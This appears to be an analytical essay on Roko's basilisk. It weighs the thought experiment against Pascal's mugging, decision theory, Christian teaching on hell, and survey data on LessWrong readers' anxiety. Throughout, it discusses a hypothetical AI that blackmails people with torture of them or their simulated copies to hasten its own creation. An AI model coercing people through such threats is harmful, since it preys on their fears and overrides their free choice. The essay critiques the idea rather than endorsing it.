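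The basilisk also demands more than the mugger does. The mugger asks for five dollars, which is so little that paying seems harmless, though part of the problem is that he can come back for more. The basilisk asks for everything at once, so the threatened harm has to be correspondingly greater or more probable to justify complying.

In a comment of December 2010, which *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, Roko wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the argument. He said they had given him the means to do himself a great deal of potential harm through a moment's carelessness, and that the probability was not very small but "more like 1/500 type numbers". This was a rough estimate of the danger to Roko as the post's author, not of the chance that somebody would build an AI that follows CEV or of the risk to an ordinary reader.

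If the chance of punishment is 1 in 500, then leaving aside rival threats, complying makes sense when the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as losing one's spare income, which doesn't require extreme numbers. A cap on disutility would avoid this conclusion only if it were so low that no fate could be 500 times as bad as giving the money. Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't avoid it either, because 1 in 500 is about twice the limit Roko had set the year before. His rule allowed him to dismiss Pascal's hell but required him to take the basilisk's punishment seriously.

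The leverage penalty barely affects the basilisk, because it reduces the probability of claims to affect enormous numbers of people, and the basilisk threatens one person with harm to that same person. The penalty would apply to a different argument from the discussion under the post. When someone suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, the reply, apparently from Roko, was that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then save 10⁴⁸ lives on average, and multiplying by one in a billion still leaves 10³⁹. This argument does have the structure of Pascal's mugging, and a penalty of 1 in 10⁵⁰ would reduce the expected number of lives saved to less than one. But it is an argument for giving money to save other people, and it doesn't depend on any threat of punishment.

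Whether the basilisk is a mugging depends on whose probability we use. *Roko's basilisk* lists about a dozen conditions that would all have to hold, including that a person should regard the pain of a reconstructed copy as their own. If nine conditions each have an even chance, given the ones before, the probability that all nine hold is 1 in 512, which is close to Roko's estimate. If each has one chance in ten, the probability is one in a billion. Neither assumption is absurd on its face, yet the results differ by a factor of about two million. Someone who starts with the lower figure can fairly say that the argument depends on the punishment being enormous. A reader who accepts Roko's estimate needs a reason to lower it, and the best candidate concerns the threat itself.

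### Would the AI carry out the threat?

On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky returned to the objection that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed. He called this the most blatant obstacle but did not think it was enough on its own, because his decision theory was meant to overcome a similar obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so two players who reason causally both defect and get $1 each. Under timeless decision theory, two players who know they reason alike can cooperate, because each knows the other will make the same choice. An agent capable of this keeps its side of a bargain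 even when it has nothing further to gain, and it might carry out a threat in the same way.

Yudkowsky also objects that this kind of cooperation requires each player to know a great deal about the other, since each would most like to be trusted and then defect. The basilisk would defect by letting people believe in the torture and then not carrying it out. A person could rule this out only by understanding the AI's reasoning well enough to distinguish an AI that would punish them from one that would not. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even if they tried. *Roko's basilisk* compares the task to an ant modelling a human being, and adds that we predict other people by using our own minds as a model, which is no help with a mind unlike ours. We would instead be telling ourselves a story about the AI, based on our own fears.

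If people's beliefs would be the same whether or not the AI carried out the punishment, the punishment cannot have made them give more. The AI then has no motive to punish them, even under the decision theory that Roko relied on. A cruel or badly designed AI might still do so, but it would not be the AI in Roko's argument. Yudkowsky put the chance that a Friendly AI, one that preserves human values, would torture people for not helping to create it at "~0". He added that if he had expected this of some design, he would have built a different one.

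The objection weakens the basilisk far more than the mugging. The mugger also gains nothing by killing his victims once someone has refused to pay. If this makes both threats 10,000 times less likely, dividing 3^^^^3 by 10,000 makes no practical difference, but Roko's 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 5 million, and a punishment a million times as bad as complying is no longer enough reason to comply. A defender could make the punishment worse again, but would then have to explain why the AI would use even more resources on a punishment that gains it nothing.

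### Refusing to be blackmailed

Yudkowsky's first response to Roko, in the comment announcing the ban, included a policy of accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. The policy is meant to make threats pointless, so it may be worth keeping even when giving in to a particular threat would lead to a better outcome.

The response to a threat need not be a flat refusal. In a discussion unrelated to the basilisk, Yudkowsky imagines dividing $10 with another person. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and will otherwise leave them both with nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than 5/6 × $6, or $5, on average, and so would have done at least as well by asking for a fair share.

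Refusing muggers has a similar rationale. One commenter on the 2007 post said that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could manipulate him by naming a large enough number, and others would learn that it worked. That is a sensible reason to refuse, but it doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem, because all the money a person could lose to future muggers is trivial compared with a small chance of 3^^^^3 deaths. Refusal suits the basilisk better, because its stakes are less lopsided and its threat depends entirely on how the victim is expected to respond.

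Nobody has proved that the policy is the best one for every agent. A more practical worry is that some people could not keep to it. Suppose an AI gained 100 units from each person who gave in and lost 1 unit punishing each person who did not. If it could not tell in advance who would give in, the AI would gain from the threat overall as long as more than one person in 101 did, and those who refused would be punished because others gave in. *Roko's basilisk* replies that an AI unable to predict a person's refusal doesn't have a good enough copy of that person to blackmail or punish. An AI that could predict refusal would leave firm refusers alone, but that offers little reassurance to anyone who expects to waver.

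Some people evidently find the idea hard to dismiss. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, 142 respondents, or 8.8 per cent, said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 11.8 per cent said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the true proportion may be different, and those who felt anxious did not necessarily do what the basilisk demands.

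## Comparisons with hell and damnation

Fear of torture after death is much older than LessWrong, and several writers have explained anxiety about the basilisk by comparing its punishment to hell. Some also see the comparison as a reason to dismiss the argument.

### A machine in the place of God

The technology journalist David Auerbach wrote in Slate in 2014 that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users, the coming of superintelligence "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". *Roko's basilisk* suggests reading "artificial intelligence" as "God" and "acausal trade" as "prayer". In *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, published by The Last Word on Nothing, the science journalist Sally Adee calls the basilisk "basically the deal offered by most religions", in which an all-powerful and benevolent being tortures people forever unless they believe in it and support its plans. This comparison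 is too broad, because many religions have no eternal hell and the basilisk demands money rather than belief.

The anthropologist Beth Singler makes a more careful comparison in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018). She treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that take a religious form. She traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and examines how LessWrong's members reacted to it, as well as their expectation that the Singularity, usually described as an event, will be a being with its own aims. These religious parallels stand out because the community hopes to perfect human rationality and regards religion as the opposite of rationality. Singler studies the people who discuss the basilisk, and when she announced the paper in 2016, she wrote that it would not debate whether the argument was valid.

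In Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*, Ed Simon compares the AI to the God of Jonathan Edwards, the Calvinist minister whose sermon "Sinners in the Hands of an Angry God" made a Connecticut congregation scream and sob in 1741. Simon calls people who fear the basilisk "Digital Calvinists" and argues that, like Edwards's listeners, they are certain about how the universe works but unsure of their own place in it. This fits Roko's suggestion that the AI might punish the less generous half of donors, since no donor could know which half they were in. Calvinism is otherwise a poor match, because Calvinists believe that God chooses whom to save and that nobody can earn salvation, whereas a person can escape Roko's AI by paying.

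### Punishment as an incentive

Edwards told his listeners that God "abhors you, and is dreadfully provoked". In his view, the damned suffer because they deserve it. Other Christians defend hell as the result of a free choice. C. S. Lewis wrote in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside", meaning that the damned have rejected God and God lets them have their way.

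Neither defence fits the basilisk, because Roko's AI is not angry with anyone and its victims have not chosen to live apart from it. The Conversation says that the basilisk and Pascal's wager both "assume a vengeful Almighty", but later says that the AI is not deliberately vengeful and would torture people to deter others from resisting it. The later description is closer to Roko's, though his AI also wants to make people contribute.

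Preachers use hell as a deterrent too, and Edwards hoped to frighten his congregation into repentance. But if sinners deserve their punishment, God has a reason to inflict it even when it can no longer change anyone's behaviour. Roko's AI has no such reason, so the objection that it would gain nothing by carrying out its threat is a serious problem for the basilisk, but not for a hell that exists to give people what they deserve.

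### Whether anyone could deserve it

Critics of hell have long argued that no finite fault can deserve an infinite punishment. Edwards replied in another sermon, "The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners", that the greater our obligation to someone, the worse it is to offend them, so a sin against an infinite God is infinitely bad. Other Christians reject endless torment and hold that the wicked eventually cease to exist or that God saves everyone in the end.

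Roko's AI might torture someone who had given away 90 per cent of their spare income, a punishment Roko himself called "unjust". The novelist Charles Stross, whom *Roko's basilisk* cites, argues that if the superintelligence emerges from a simpler AI that repeatedly improves itself, people alive today will have only an indirect part in its creation. He compares blaming them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. Roko's AI could ignore the question of blame, since it cares about results, but it would gain little by threatening people with so little influence over its arrival.

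A utilitarian AI would still have to keep the punishment in proportion to the benefit. About 150,000 people die each day. If the threat brings the AI into existence one day sooner and the AI then tortures 10,000 people, it has saved 15 lives for each person it tortures. Some utilitarians might accept this if the torture were brief. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be right to torture one person for 50 years if this kept dust specks out of the eyes of enough other people. But if the torture never ended, its total harm would be infinite, and no finite number of lives saved could make up for it. The popular version of the basilisk, in which the AI tortures people for eternity, therefore contradicts the reasoning meant to motivate the AI, unless the benefit of its arriving sooner is also infinite.

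Roko's AI is supposed to be good, which raises another old question about hell. Someone who thinks a good God would never torture people forever can conclude either that there is no hell or that the God who runs it is not good. Faced with a similar choice about the AI, Yudkowsky denied that it would torture anyone, while Roko rejected CEV.

### People who never heard

Christians disagree about what happens to people who never hear the gospel. Paul writes in Romans that the created world leaves people "without excuse", and some Christians hold that nobody can be saved without faith in Christ. But in Luke's gospel, Jesus says that a servant who did not know his master's wishes will get a lighter beating than one who did. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that people who do not know the gospel, through no fault of their own, may be saved if they sincerely seek God.

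If ignorance of God excuses people from damnation, missionaries may be endangering the people they teach. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), Annie Dillard retells a story in which an Inuit hunter asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had not known about God and sin. The priest says no. "Then why," the hunter asks, "did you tell me?" A missionary can answer that the gospel offers something good, and that ignorance excuses people without guaranteeing their salvation.

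Someone who passes on the basilisk argument can't give that answer, because people who have never heard of the danger are completely safe and those who hear about it gain nothing. The narrator of Ben Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* calls keeping quiet about it "a kind of reverse-evangelism". *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* tries to practise this while discussing the subject at length. Its author, who still takes the threat seriously, intends the post only for people who already doubt that they can safely ignore the basilisk, and asks those who have firmly decided to ignore such threats not to read it.

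The exemption makes sense because a threat cannot influence someone who has never heard it. By the same reasoning, people who have heard the argument and don't believe it should also be exempt, but Roko's description does not exempt them. Auerbach wrote that the basilisk poses no threat to anyone who rejects the theories behind it, and *Roko's basilisk* compares it to a voodoo doll, which works only on believers. Simon's Orbiter essay likens a person who rejects the basilisk to a potential convert who rejects the one true God. But much Christian teaching holds that unbelief condemns a person, whereas Roko's AI would have no reason to punish someone who firmly disbelieves.

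In Roth's story, engineers who take the thought experiment seriously build the AI, which finds its existence boring and painful and takes revenge on the people who helped create it. This rival punisher exists only because people tried to appease the basilisk. It resembles Edwards's God more than Roko's AI does, because it punishes people for what they have done to it rather than to influence anyone.

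### Punishing a copy

The AI could punish anyone still alive when it arrived, but to punish someone who had already died, it would have to make a copy of them. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces an explanation from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI threatens to copy a person's mind and torture the copy "for billions of subjective years". The reasoning, as Chivers explains it, is that a perfect copy "would essentially be you".

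Some philosophers think a person survives wherever their memories and character continue in the right way, so they might agree that a copy of you would be you. Yudkowsky goes further and holds that every instance of the same mental pattern is equally you. Others think a person is a particular living body or a soul. On their view, the copy would be someone else who wrongly remembered being you.

Belief in bodily resurrection raises the same problem. In 1978 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit that it burned in 457, but say that God recreated it the following year. Van Inwagen objected that God could have made only a perfect duplicate, because Augustine's hand never touched the new pages. He thought the same would be true of a human body that God reassembled.

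According to *Roko's basilisk*, the threat is meaningless to anyone who doesn't regard the copy as themselves, because they will never feel its pain. This is an overstatement, since people also care about what happens to others. If the copy is another person, the AI is threatening a hostage, which is closer to Pascal's mugging than to damnation. It would also be punishing the copy for a decision that someone else made.

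Copying a dead person might be impossible because most of the information needed to reconstruct their mind has disappeared. An all-knowing God would not have this difficulty. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the AI might instead simulate roughly average people who are thinking the same thoughts as the person it wants to punish. These people would share the victim's worries but not the victim's memories, so they would not be the victim under most theories of identity.

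If a copy of a person counts as that person, the AI has less reason to threaten anyone, because it could also bring back the people who died before it arrived, and a delay would no longer cause 150,000 permanent deaths a day. If copies don't count, those deaths are permanent, but the AI can't punish anyone who has already died. A defender might reply that the AI could have good records of a few LessWrong users and poor ones of almost everyone else, or that delay would still prolong a great deal of suffering.

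Another argument avoids the question of identity by suggesting that you may already be the copy. Roko didn't use it, but Stuart Armstrong had posted a version on LessWrong a few months earlier. Suppose an AI runs 999 simulations of your life, all identical to the original until you decide whether to help it. You can't tell which one you are, so you might put the chance that you are in a simulation at 999 in 1,000. You would then have a selfish reason to comply even if you thought a copy was a different person. But the AI would face the same uncertainty. Unlike the God of Christian doctrine, who has no superior, it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was simulating it to see how it treated people, and might punish it for torturing them.

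### Fear and ridicule

The likeness to hell helps explain why people make fun of the basilisk. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes it as a meme for mocking LessWrong, or "tech geeks more broadly". People who pride themselves on being rational and look down on religion are easy to mock if they seem to have invented a hell and become afraid of it.

The comparison with hell may also help to explain why people fear the basilisk. In a LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter recalled reading the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The commenter had always considered the probability of hell "ludicrously tiny", but it seemed to go up after they read this work of fiction. A vivid account of an AI's torture chamber could have the same effect.

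The resemblance to hell does not refute Roko's argument, whose premises are true or false whether or not the conclusion sounds religious. A Christian who believes in hell would have no reason to count the resemblance against it. At most, the comparison gives people a reason to distrust their dread. If people have imagined punishing gods in many times and places, then finding a punishing AI frightening and easy to imagine is little evidence that one will exist.

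There is little evidence for Simon's claim that LessWrong's users fear the basilisk as much as Edwards's listeners feared God. Roko's post gave a second-hand report of one anonymous person at the Singularity Institute who had suffered "terrible nightmares" about the idea. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused psychological damage to "at least some readers", without giving a number. RationalWiki's editors also received emails from distressed readers, several of whom knew that the idea was silly but worried anyway. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that "only a few" members seemed to take it very seriously, and that people who spoke confidently about who was affected didn't know anyone who was.

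The 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers also asked them to give the longest time they had spent worrying about the basilisk. Of the 1,518 people who answered, 714 had never worried and 711 had worried for an hour or less. Only 13 had worried for a month or more. About 5 per cent of those asked thought Roko's argument was correct, but eight of these 75 people also said they didn't know what the basilisk was.

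The best-known case of lasting fear is Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a group known as the Zizians. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that "I would be tortured until the end of the universe". The post is evidence of what LaSota feared, but it doesn't establish that the fear caused the violence later linked to the group. The threat also differed from the one in Roko's post, because LaSota expected a coalition of unfriendly AIs to punish anyone who kept trying to save the world.
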